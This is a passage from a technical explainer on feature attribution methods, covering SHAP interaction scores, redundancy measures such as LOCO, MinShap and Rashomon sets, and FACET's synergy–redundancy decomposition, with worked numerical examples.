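| SHAP value of the first bit | ⅛ | ⅛ |
| SHAP value of the second bit | ⅛ | −⅜ |

In the OR case, either bit alone produces the output of 1, so each can substitute for the other. In the AND case, the second bit is 0 and prevents the first from raising the output, and the first can't substitute for the second. Yet the pair score is the same in both cases, as are the first bit's SHAP value (⅛) and main effect (¼).

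The second bit's main effect does differ between OR and AND. It is ¼ for OR, in the same direction as the first bit's main effect, and −¼ for AND. So the difference appears in the full set of scores for the row, but not in the pair score or in anything reported about the first bit.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the signs of main effects and interactions in this way for a random forest trained to predict house prices from 13 features. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes: when the main effects lowered the predicted price, the interaction raised it. They suspect that correlation between the features was responsible. However, they replaced absent features with their averages, and under that method an additive model has pair scores of zero however strongly its features are correlated. The forest must therefore have learned a function in which the effects overlap. Correlation may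 have contributed to this during training, but the scores don't show that the features carry the same information.

### The parity of three bits

Aghilar and colleagues give an example, the parity of three bits, in which pair scores fail for a different reason. Parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If all inputs are equally common, the expected output is ½ until all three bits are known, when it becomes 0 or 1. The second-order difference for two bits is therefore 0 when the third is unknown and ½ or −½ when it is known.

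The Shapley interaction index averages the two cases and gives each pair ¼ or −¼. The sign only reflects whether the output is 1 or 0, and nothing in the score indicates that all three bits are necessary. The theorem of Aghilar and colleagues puts Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap in a separate category, in which pairs score zero. This is correct only if those indices extend to groups of three. When they stop at pairs, they also have to put the joint contribution somewhere:

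| Index | Pair score when the index stops at pairs | Pair score when it includes triples |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | ±¼ | ±¼ |
| n-Shapley values | ±¼ | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | ±⅙ | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ±¼ | 0 |

For all four indices, the score for the triple is ½ or −½, the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Aghilar and colleagues derive this third-order term in their proof, so interaction scores can show the effect, though pairwise scores alone do not.

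They also acknowledge that the theorem describes an exact failure on one small example and doesn't prove impossibility for all data. The same problem arises whenever a function has interactions among three or more features but no lower-order effects. This may be rare in tabular data, since such interactions usually accounted for very little of the prediction variance in tests by Cheon and colleagues.

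Still, the sign of a third-order score is as ambiguous as that of a pair score. For parity, the score is positive when the output is 1 and negative when the output is 0, although the three bits interact in the same way in both cases. Aghilar and colleagues would replace signed scores with separate amounts for each feature's unique, redundant and synergistic contributions.

### Labels for how a feature acts

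Oh's method was designed to resolve this ambiguity. It compares a feature's effect alone with its effect when all the other features take the row's values. To compute these effects, it takes a background row from the training data and evaluates the model on the original row, the background row, and a copy of each with that one feature's value taken from the other. It repeats this for many background rows and averages the results.

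The four inputs also show what the remaining features do without the feature in question, and this third effect separates substitution from blocking. The method gives each feature in a row one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| inactive | no relevant effect, alone or in context |
| standalone | about the same effect alone and in context |
| amplified | the other features strengthen the effect |
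| reversed | the other features change its direction |
| redundant | the other features weaken the effect but reproduce at least half of what is lost |
| gated | the other features weaken or block the effect without replacing it |

In the OR example, each bit alone adds ¼ to the expected output, but the first adds nothing once the second bit is known, so the first is redundant. In the AND example, the second bit lowers the expected output by ¼, so the first bit is gated.

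Oh tested the labels on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks trained on functions with known mechanisms. The method identified 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones, and its overall accuracy was 86–88%. A rule based only on a feature's main effect and the sign of its pair score identified none of the redundant or gated cases, partly because it never assigns either label. Always guessing "redundant" would have identified every redundant case but no gated ones.

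Oh's rules worked about as well when applied to n-Shapley values, with the total attribution of the other features as the third effect. Overall accuracy was 84–91%, depending on the variant. Knowing which feature was the partner and the sign of its main effect raised this to 91–94%. Oh therefore presents the labels as the contribution, rather than better interaction detection. The method was slightly worse than existing indices at finding which pairs interact.

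In random forests trained on four real datasets, 45–57% of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. An entry is one feature in one row, and Oh compared 3,993 pairs of entries whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Even when both entries were for the same feature in different rows, the labels differed in 36% of pairs. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines but was labelled standalone in one and amplified in the other.

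These percentages cover only 812 of 3,360 entries, because Oh kept only features with a relevant effect and a stable label. The labels are also not an independent standard of truth on real data, so the comparison shows only that SHAP values do not determine them. Oh did not run a user study to test whether the labels would help users make better decisions.

A model of medical insurance charges shows what such labels can add. Smoking on its own greatly raised the predicted charge. On average, the other features raised this effect by $7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30 and lowered it by $8,804 for other smokers. A single SHAP value would combine the standalone effect with these adjustments.

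The label "redundant" describes the model's behaviour, not the data, so it would not identify columns that carry the same information. When Oh added a near-copy of a feature, XGBoost relied mainly on one version, and the method labelled the copy inactive in 72% of rows.

### Computing the scores

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, while 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Computing one pair score exactly for an arbitrary model with d features requires all 2ᵈ coalition values, although the same values can be reused for every pair. This is manageable for ten features. Aghilar and colleagues evaluated all 1,024 coalitions of ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) in the language model GPT-2.

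Tree ensembles allow faster exact algorithms, as they do for ordinary SHAP values. In Oh's tests with eight features, exact pair scores took 0.01–0.26 seconds per row for tree models, compared with 0.09–1.8 seconds for a method that works with any model. When Oh hid five interacting pairs among 100 features, the tree algorithm took about 8 seconds per row and recovered 84% of the pairs. With 200 features, it took 17 seconds and recovered 74%. The algorithm missed pairs mostly because the trained models do not reproduce the true function perfectly.

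Finding the features that interact with anything before looking for their partners can save time. Oh first scores each feature's interaction with all the others together, which takes a number of evaluations proportional to the number of features, and then computes pair scores for the top 12. In the same experiment, all ten interacting features passed the first stage even when there were 200 candidates. With 50 features, this reduced the time from 41 seconds to 4 and missed no more pairs than the full search. Because positive and negative interactions can partly cancel within a feature's total, Oh ranks the features by absolute values.

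Interactions are harder to compute for language models because each word or word fragment in a long text can be a feature, so *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) approximates them with pairwise Shapley-Taylor scores. A language model outputs one number for each possible next token, so each pair's score is also a vector. The study uses the magnitude of this vector as a single measure of strength, which discards the direction of the effect.

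Newer methods search for larger interactions by assuming that only a few of the possible terms matter. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), Butler, Agarwal and colleagues mask different parts of the input, fit a tree ensemble to the language model's outputs, and extract the important interactions from the trees. This avoids testing every group separately, but it depends on the trees capturing the right groups. Parity would be a difficult case for trees built one split at a time, because splitting first on any of the three bits does not improve the prediction.

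## Redundancy: when one feature can replace another

XGBoost mostly ignored the near-copy in Oh's test, but a model trained without the original would probably have used it. As with the distances in kilometres and miles, "redundant" can mean three things:

- **In the data:** the other features determine the feature's value, or nearly do.
- **In a trained model:** the model's output stays about the same when it loses the feature.
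- **After retraining:** a new model trained without the feature predicts the target about as well.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) uses a strict definition of redundancy, under which a feature is redundant if changing its value never changes the trained model's output, whatever values the other features have. The paper shows that checking this is usually coNP-complete even for additive models, which means that no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. In practice, analysts replace the feature with something else and measure how much worse the predictions become.

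### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9. Each accounts for 81% of the other's variance, so they are largely redundant in the data. The target is x₁ + x₂, and a model has learned this formula exactly. The target's variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8.

If we replace x₂ with its mean of 0, the model outputs x₁. Its error is x₂, which has a variance of 1, or 26% of the target's variance. If we instead retrain on x₁ alone, the new model predicts 1.9x₁, because x₂ is on average 0.9x₁. The remaining error is the part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict, which has a variance of 0.19, or 5% of the target's.

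The old model could do equally well if we replaced x₂ with 0.9x₁ instead of the mean. Most of the 26% therefore comes from using the mean, not from losing the information in x₂.

Now let the target be x₁ − x₂. The features are the same and retraining on x₁ leaves the same error variance of 0.19, but the variance of the target is only 0.2:

| Target | Variance of the target | Error after filling in the mean of x₂ | Error after retraining on x₁ |
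|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 3.8 | 26% | 5% |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | 500% | 95% |

This contrast grows with the correlation. If the correlation is ρ, retraining without x₂ leaves (1 − ρ)/2 of the target's variance unexplained when the target is the sum, and (1 + ρ)/2 when it is the difference. At ρ = 0.99, these are 0.5% and 99.5%. Deleting one of two highly correlated columns can therefore remove almost all of a model's accuracy if the target depends on the small gap between them. Heat flow through a wall, for example, depends on the difference between the temperatures on its two sides.

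Marginal SHAP does not show any of this, because in a linear model it does not account for correlation between features. The mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.8 for both features and both targets.

### Why averaging hides redundancy

SHAP explains outputs, so a natural remedy is to use a value function that measures accuracy instead. Let v(S) be the predictive power of a feature set S, measured here as the share of the target's variance that the best possible model explains using only those features.

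Suppose either of two features is enough for perfect predictions, so v is 1 for each feature alone and for both together. Whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Yet we could drop either one without making the predictions worse. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) describes this game with two identical AI models as the players. In a simulation with three models, an exact clone of the strongest model also received a high Shapley value although it added nothing new.

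Each feature also gets ½ if the two explain separate halves of the variance, or if the target is the XOR of two independent random bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1), which neither bit can predict alone. Removing a feature with a Shapley value of ½ can therefore cause a loss of 0, ½ or 1.

The correlated features come close to two of these cases. For the sum, x₁ explains 95% of the variance alone and adds 5% when x₂ is already included. For the difference, x₁ explains 5% alone and adds 95% when x₂ is already included. Its Shapley value is 50% of the variance for both targets.

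Averages can still be useful for finding relevant features. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested two global Shapley methods: SAGE, which divides up a model's performance, and Shapley effects, which divide up the variance of its output. On one synthetic dataset, both usually identified the six relevant features, while mean absolute SHAP rarely did. On a dataset with fewer examples of the rarer class per feature, none of the methods reliably found all six. The experiments did not vary the correlation between features, so they do not show how redundancy affects the methods.

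### Leaving one feature out

The direct way to find out whether a feature is replaceable is to retrain without it. LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", is the resulting loss of predictive power:

LOCO of feature j = v(all features) − v(all features except j)

LOCO measures how much predictive power feature j adds when the model already has all the other features. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out in *Feature Importance* that the Shapley value of predictive power is a weighted average of such differences over all subsets of the other features. They conclude that it takes much more computation than LOCO and offers little beyond it.

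For a linear model, they measure the loss in units of squared error and give the formula

LOCO of feature j = (coefficient of j)² × (variance of j that the other features cannot predict)

In the example above, this is 1 × 0.19 for both targets, which becomes 5% or 95% when we divide by the target's variance.

If two features are exact copies, the other features predict each one perfectly, so both have a LOCO score of zero, however large their coefficients. Both scores are correct, because we can drop either column as long as we keep the other. But an analyst who deletes every column with a score of zero will delete both and lose the information they share. It is safer to delete one column at a time and recompute the scores.

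Verdinelli and Wasserman are concerned about a different mistake, which is to conclude from a zero that the target does not depend on the feature. They compare LOCO with the Shapley value for the target βx₁ + γ(x₂ + … + x_d), where each feature has a variance of 1:

| Which features the formula uses | Relation between the columns | LOCO of x₁ | Shapley value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| only x₁ | independent | β² | β² |
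| only x₁ | all identical | 0 | β²/d |
| all except x₁ | independent | 0 | 0 |
| all except x₁ | all identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

(The paper gives γ²d² for the last Shapley value, but that is more than the target's whole variance.)

They regard both scores as misleading when the columns are identical. However, the data then look the same whether the target was computed from x₁ or from its copies, so no score based on the data can distinguish these two cases. A score of zero is correct in both cases for deciding whether x₁ is replaceable.

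Their preferred version of LOCO divides the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this recovers the squared coefficient. For x₁ it gives 1 for both the sum and the difference, so it measures how strongly the target depends on the feature but no longer measures how easily other features could replace it. For exact copies, it would require dividing zero by zero. König and colleagues instead refine LOCO by separating the effects of interaction from those of dependence within a score.

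### Taking the minimum

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, keep the random orders of the Shapley value but take a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. They illustrate the idea with a chain in which x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃, and x₃ influences the target. The first feature has a variance of 1, and each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Once x₃ is known, the other two features are useless. The contributions, in units of explained variance, are:

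| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds | x₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three features have positive Shapley values, but only x₃ has a positive minimum.

The method relies on a condition called null monotonicity, under which a feature that adds nothing to a coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition. Zheng and Raskutti prove that, under this condition, a feature's minimum is zero exactly when its LOCO score is zero. If the minimum is zero, the feature adds nothing to some coalition, and therefore nothing to the full set of other features. Conversely, if the LOCO score is zero, the feature adds nothing to the full set of other features, which is one of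 the coalitions. The minimum is then zero, because more information never lowers the predictive power of the best possible model and so no contribution can be negative.

In theory, then, MinShap and LOCO select the same features, but MinShap has a statistical advantage. LOCO compares two trained models, and chance can easily make the estimated difference between them positive. MinShap keeps a feature only if its estimated contribution exceeds a threshold in every sampled order.

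A random sample of the orders can be enough. If k other features together make a feature redundant, the chance that it comes after all of them in a random order is 1/(k + 1). With eight such features the chance is 1/9, so 50 random orders have a 99.7% chance of including at least one in which the redundant feature comes after all eight.

Zheng and Raskutti tested the method on four kinds of simulated data with 20 features, of which eight or ten were relevant. They drew 3,000 rows at a time, repeated each simulation 100 times and trained XGBoost models. To measure stability, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features chosen in both of two runs by the number chosen in either:

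| Simulated target | MinShap | LOCO | LOCO with stability selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly linear, with two products | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| nonlinear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| interactions that switch on and off | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

MinShap was also more accurate than plain LOCO, which kept many irrelevant features. Stability selection repeats LOCO on random halves of the data and keeps the features LOCO chooses at least 80% of the time. It matched MinShap's accuracy on three of the four targets but took much longer.

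For XGBoost on data about 1,599 red wines, MinShap and LOCO usually selected the same four of 11 features, with almost equal prediction errors (0.4045 and 0.4027). MinShap selected the same features in every split of the data, but LOCO's selections varied, with a Jaccard index of 0.69. For a random forest on California house prices, MinShap selected only latitude, longitude and median income. The error was 8% higher than with the seven features LOCO usually selected, so some of the discarded features were still useful.

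Requiring a feature to pass in every order also makes the method conservative. It missed more of the relevant features when samples were small or many features were relevant, and LOCO did better in those cases. Zheng and Raskutti suggest relaxing the rule in such cases so that a feature only needs to pass in most orders.

### Where the minimum fails

XOR violates null monotonicity because a bit that adds no information alone determines the target once the other bit is known. Each bit's minimum contribution is therefore zero, so MinShap discards both, although removing either one makes the target unpredictable. LOCO gives each bit the full score of 1.

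Zheng and Raskutti exclude XOR by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it. But the assumption still allows similar cases. If the target is the product of two independent standard normal features, knowing one feature changes the target's spread but not its mean, so each feature alone explains none of the variance. Their proof assumes that a feature reduces squared error whenever it changes the target's distribution, but it does so only when it changes the target's mean.

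The simulations hardly test this weakness. In two of the four, the features that matter only when multiplied together are correlated, so each has some predictive power alone.

A feature can also become useful only once another feature is known, even without any interaction between them. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which smoking causes both cancer and gum chewing, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. Earache alone does not help predict cancer. But among gum chewers, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers, so earache helps predict cancer once gum chewing is known.

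Suppose smoking and earache are independent and have equal variance, gum chewing is their sum, and the data do not include smoking. Gum chewing alone then explains half of the variation in cancer risk that smoking causes. Adding earache explains the other half, because gum chewing minus earache equals smoking. MinShap would still discard earache, because its contribution is zero when it is added first.

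Zheng and Raskutti argue that null monotonicity follows from faithfulness if the target does not influence any feature. In their proof, they consider only associations that arise when the target influences a feature, and overlook those that arise from a shared cause such as smoking.

Exact copies cause a different problem because each copy adds nothing once the other is known. Both minimums are therefore zero, as are both LOCO scores. Null monotonicity holds and the theorem is correct, but the features with positive scores no longer form a sufficient set. To guarantee that they do, Zheng and Raskutti also require the smallest sufficient set to be unique, and here there are two such sets, each containing one of the copies.

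### Taking the maximum

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, measure a feature's importance by its largest contribution to any coalition of features. Their example is a scientist who wants to know which genes are related to a disease. If several genes carry the same information, all of them should count as important, even though a model needs only one.

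The paper's example has three independent yes-or-no features and a target that is "yes" when f₁ and at least one of f₂ and f₃ are "yes". The function v measures how many bits of information a set of features gives about the target. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f₁ and 0.15 for each of the others. As with conditional SHAP, copies split the credit. Adding three copies of f₁ lowers its value to 0.15, below the new value of 0.18 for each of f₂ and f₃. The maximum contributions are 0.75 for f₁ and 0.25 for each of f₂ and f₃, with or without the copies.

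Catav and colleagues prove that the maximum is the smallest score that is never below the feature's LOCO score and never rises when other features are removed. Calculating it exactly can require training a model on every subset of features, which means more than a million models for 20 features.

The maximum avoids overlooking a feature that is useful in some context, but it does not show whether the feature is replaceable:

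| Score of each feature | Two exact copies | Two separate effects | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive power alone | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| LOCO | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Minimum | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | ½ | 1 |

With two features, each feature has only two possible contributions, one when it is added first and one when it is added last. Swapping these two numbers does not change their average, minimum or maximum, which are 50%, 5% and 95% for both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ when the features have a correlation of 0.9. Only the scores tied to one position, a feature's predictive power on its own (first) and LOCO (last), show that x₂ is nearly dispensable for the sum and essential for the difference.

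*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2022) criticises the maximum because it takes a lot of computation, underestimates correlated features that interact, and gives credit to features unrelated to the target. Earache gets such credit because it contributes when added after gum chewing. The paper's alternative first removes from the other features everything that depends on the feature being scored, then measures what that feature adds to the rest. Removing everything that depends on earache from gum chewing leaves only the information about smoking, to which earache adds nothing, so earache scores zero. Two exact copies each still get the full score, because removing everything related to one also removes the other. The score therefore shows which features are related to the target but doesn't show which ones we could do without.

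### Why one trained model cannot settle the question

LOCO and the other scores based on predictive power require training new models. Examining the existing model would take less computation, but how that model uses a feature depends partly on which of several equivalent solutions training produced.

Harel and colleagues give the example of two regression methods applied to two identical features. Lasso puts all the weight on one feature, while ridge regression divides it equally, and the two models make the same predictions. If we replace the feature that lasso uses with its mean, the lasso model loses all its predictive power, but replacing the other feature has no effect. The ridge model makes errors whichever feature we replace. Neither result shows that a new model would need only one of the two features.

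Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much one model depends on a feature by its model reliance, a form of permutation importance:

model reliance = loss when the feature's values come from other rows / normal loss

A reliance of 1 means scrambling the feature does not change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means scrambling it doubles the loss. Retraining without the feature compares two different models, so it does not measure how much either model relies on the feature.

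Suppose the target is x plus noise, both with a variance of 1, and the data contain x twice, as x₁ and x₂. Every model of the form wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ makes the same predictions. Scrambling x₁ raises the squared error from 1 to 1 + 2w²:

| Weight on x₁ | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

### Studying all the good models

Fisher and colleagues therefore consider every model in a chosen class whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They call this a Rashomon set. A feature's model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on that feature among these models.

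If the highest reliance is low, no good model depends much on the feature, and we can discard it with little loss in performance. If the lowest is well above 1, every good model depends on it. Each copy in the table has a range from 1 to 3, so some good models do not use it and others depend on it heavily. A useless column would have a range close to 1 at both ends. Model class reliance can therefore distinguish a replaceable feature from a useless one, while LOCO gives both a score of zero.

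The range depends on which models the class allows. With weights of 2 and −1 on the two copies, the predictions stay the same, but the reliance on x₁ rises to 9. Fisher and colleagues limit the size of the coefficients so that reliance cannot grow without bound. A larger ε also widens the range, so the analyst has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Since they could not inspect the system, they studied models that predicted its scores relatively accurately. They found that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

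Finding the range requires searching the whole Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues could do this for linear and kernel models but left it as an open problem for neural networks. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good tree in a class of small decision trees, so the range can be calculated directly. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) does something similar for additive models, using linear programming to find the lower end of the range.

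These methods may give different results on different samples. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets were unstable, and proposes describing a feature's importance across all the good models instead of just one. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to data in which some relevant variables are missing.

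A single model can give a misleading ranking of features. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks features by the effect of leaving each one out, using the best tree, the best 100 trees or the best 10,000. It compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On a bank dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a τ of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, while the ranking from 100 trees had a τ of 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a τ of 0.71. A modest number of good models may therefore be enough, but it is hard to know in advance whether a single model is.

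Automated machine learning software already produces many candidate models. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) adds a dashboard to such software that compares the three most important features of the reference model with those that rank highest in most of the near-optimal models. The dashboard cannot make this comparison for some combined models because the software provides no importance scores for them.

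Separate ranges for each feature don't show which feature can replace which. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) represents each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature, which preserves this information. For the two copies above, the points lie on a curve from (1, 3) to (3, 1). No good model is at (1, 1), so we can drop either copy but not both.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) finds a likely pair of substitutes among sparse linear models, which use only a few of the available features. In a test with a known answer, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, and the two had similar importance scores across the saved models. The study suggests that they are correlated and nearly interchangeable. Similar scores alone would be weak evidence of this. The evidence would be stronger if good models regularly contained one of the two but rarely both,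 and if a model without either performed clearly worse.

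## Splitting SHAP vectors into synergy, redundancy and independence

Retraining and searching a Rashomon set both require many models. Ittner and colleagues use a single trained model to find features that substitute for each other or work together. Their method compares the SHAP values of two features across a dataset and divides the first feature's contribution into three shares. Synergy is the share the feature contributes by working with the second, redundancy is the share that overlaps with the second's contribution, and independence is the rest. The calculation doesn't use the target, so redundancy here describes overlap in the model's behaviour.

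The method comes from the consulting firm BCG, which released it as part of FACET, a free Python library announced in January 2021 (BCG, 2021).

### SHAP values as vectors

In a dataset with n rows, feature i has n SHAP values, which form its SHAP vector pᵢ. We can picture this vector as an arrow in a space with one axis per row. Adding the SHAP vectors of all the features gives the model's predictions minus the average prediction.

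The squared length of an arrow is the sum of the feature's squared SHAP values, so features with large contributions have long arrows. If two features' SHAP values each average zero, the cosine of the angle between their arrows is the correlation between their contributions. If the arrows point in the same direction, the contributions rise and fall together. If they are at right angles, the contributions are uncorrelated, and if they point in opposite directions, the contributions have opposite signs in every row.

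Each pair of features i and j also has one SHAP interaction value per row. These values form the interaction vector pᵢⱼ, which is equal to pⱼᵢ.

The method repeatedly projects one vector onto another. The projection of p onto q is the multiple of q closest to p, and the remainder of p is perpendicular to q. This is the same as regressing p on q without an intercept, where the projection is the fitted part and the remainder is the residual.

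### The four steps

For feature i with respect to feature j, the steps are:

1. **Synergy** is the projection of the SHAP vector onto the interaction vector: sᵢⱼ = (pᵢ · pᵢⱼ / |pᵢⱼ|²) pᵢⱼ
2. **Autonomy** is the remainder: aᵢⱼ = pᵢ − sᵢⱼ
3. **Redundancy** is the projection of this remainder onto the other feature's autonomy vector: rᵢⱼ = (aᵢⱼ · aⱼᵢ / |aⱼᵢ|²) aⱼᵢ
4. **Independence** is what is left: uᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − rᵢⱼ

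The dot means multiplying two vectors row by row and adding the products. Dividing the squared length of each component by the squared length of pᵢ gives the three shares, Sᵢⱼ, Rᵢⱼ and Iᵢⱼ.

The shares sum to one by Pythagoras' theorem. The synergy and autonomy vectors are perpendicular, so |pᵢ|² = |sᵢⱼ|² + |aᵢⱼ|². The redundancy and independence vectors are perpendicular too, so |aᵢⱼ|² = |rᵢⱼ|² + |uᵢⱼ|². Substituting the second equation into the first and dividing by |pᵢ|² gives Sᵢⱼ + Rᵢⱼ + Iᵢⱼ = 1.

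The method has to remove synergy before measuring redundancy. In the model x₁x₂, where the features are independent and average zero, both have the SHAP value ½x₁x₂ in every row. Comparing the SHAP vectors directly would suggest that the features are interchangeable, although they share no information. FACET offers a direct comparison, called association, for cases where interaction values are unavailable, but BCG X's *facet.inspection.base.ModelInspector* reference page warns that synergy can inflate it.

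### Why the shares are asymmetric

A small worked example shows how the two features in a pair can get different shares. Take the model x₁ + 2x₁x₂, where each feature is 1 or −1 and the four combinations are equally common. With the marginal value function, the values are:

| x₁ | x₂ | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
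| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The SHAP vector of x₂ is identical to the interaction vector, so x₂'s synergy with x₁ is 1. The SHAP vector of x₁ has a squared length of 8, and its projection onto the interaction vector has a squared length of 4, so x₁'s synergy with x₂ is ½. These values match the model, in which x₂ only modifies the effect of x₁, while x₁ also has an effect of its own.

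The autonomy vector of x₂ is zero, so the redundancy formula for x₁ divides by zero. The synergy formula also divides by zero when two features do not interact. The natural solution is to count a projection onto a zero vector as zero, as the examples below do. The other half of x₁'s contribution is then independent.

Redundancy can be asymmetric as well, but only because of synergy. It follows from the definitions that

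Rᵢⱼ = (1 − Sᵢⱼ) × cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the two autonomy vectors, which is the same from both sides. If two features do not interact, their redundancies are therefore equal, even if one of them matters far more to the model.

BCG X's *Getting started with FACET* explains the asymmetry differently, using a model that predicts house prices from house size and number of bedrooms. It claims that the number of bedrooms has the higher redundancy because house size contains more of the same information and can better make up for a missing feature. But in an additive model of house prices, the formula gives both features the same redundancy, so it cannot be used to decide which one is better to keep.

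### Correcting the interaction vector

According to BCG X's *Release Notes*, redundancy between features can affect SHAP interaction values and inflate synergy, especially when two features are highly redundant. Since version 1.1, FACET has therefore made each interaction vector perpendicular to the main-effect vectors of both features. This removes any part of the interaction vector that a combination of the two main effects could reproduce.

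The problem is easiest to see with the conditional value function. Suppose the model's output is x₁, which averages zero, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Knowing either feature reveals the output, so the function assigns x₁ to each feature alone and to the pair. Each feature gets a SHAP value of ½x₁. The pair score is x₁ − x₁ − x₁ + 0 = −x₁, and the interaction value is half of that, −½x₁.

The SHAP vectors and the interaction vector now lie on the same line, so the first step assigns everything to synergy, as if two copies of the same column were useful only in combination. The main effect, x₁, also lies on that line, so making the interaction vector perpendicular to the main effect leaves nothing. Synergy then falls to 0 and redundancy becomes 1, as it should for identical columns.

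When inputs are correlated, Enouen and Liu also distinguish the two sources of a pair term, calling it synergy if its covariance component is positive and redundancy if that component is negative.

Correlation between features can also distort synergy under the marginal value function. In the model x₁x₂², with standard normal features, the main effect of x₁ is x₁ and the interaction value is ½x₁(x₂² − 1). If the features are independent, these are uncorrelated and the synergy of x₁ with x₂ is 0.33. At a correlation of 0.9, rows with an extreme x₁ usually have a large x₂² too, so the interaction vector becomes positively correlated with the main effect. The synergy then rises to 0.85 without the correction, but is 0.31 with it. The value of 0.31 is more sensible because the model has not changed.

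### Tests on constructed data

Ittner and colleagues prove the basic properties of the decomposition and demonstrate it on a constructed dataset and model. This demonstration can show whether the shares match relations built into the data, which is a separate question from whether they predict the effect of removing a feature.

The true relations are also known in BCG X's tutorial for the software, *Water Drilling Incident Classification with Facet*, which simulates 500 drilling operations and whether each led to an incident. The log odds of an incident include the product of the weight on the drill bit and its rotation speed, which have no separate effects. They also include linear terms for the depth of the well, the density of the drilling mud and the rate of penetration, which is how fast the drill advances. Two more columns repeat existing information: the inverse of the rate of penetration,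 and the hole diameter, which is simulated as the depth plus a little noise. The best model, a LightGBM classifier, was right about 85% of the time.

| Pair | How the simulation relates them | FACET's result |
|---|---|---|
| rotation speed, weight on bit | only their product matters | synergy 81% and 70% |
| rate of penetration, its inverse | each determines the other | redundancy 85% both ways |
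| hole diameter, depth | correlation of about 0.999 | redundancy 51% for hole diameter |

FACET identified the right pairs, but the percentages are lower than expected from the simulation. Under the definitions, both features in a pure product have 100% synergy on the log-odds scale. The difference presumably comes from the fitted model, which was trained on only 500 rows.

The 51% is harder to reconcile with BCG X's interpretation of redundancy as the share of a feature's information that another feature duplicates, because depth duplicates almost all the information in hole diameter. The trees probably split the two columns at different points, so the columns' contributions are less alike than the columns themselves. The score therefore measures how similarly this model uses the two columns.

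BCG X then removed the inverse rate of penetration and trained a new model, in which the original rate became more important. BCG X does not report the new model's accuracy, but a drop would have been surprising because a tree can make the same splits with a number as with its inverse.

### The diabetes example

FACET's introductory example uses real data on patients with diabetes. A random forest of 200 trees takes their age, sex, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and six blood measurements, and predicts how far the disease has progressed after one year. Four of the blood measurements concern cholesterol: the total (TC), low-density lipoproteins (LDL), high-density lipoproteins (HDL), and the ratio of the total to HDL (TCH). A fifth is called LTG.

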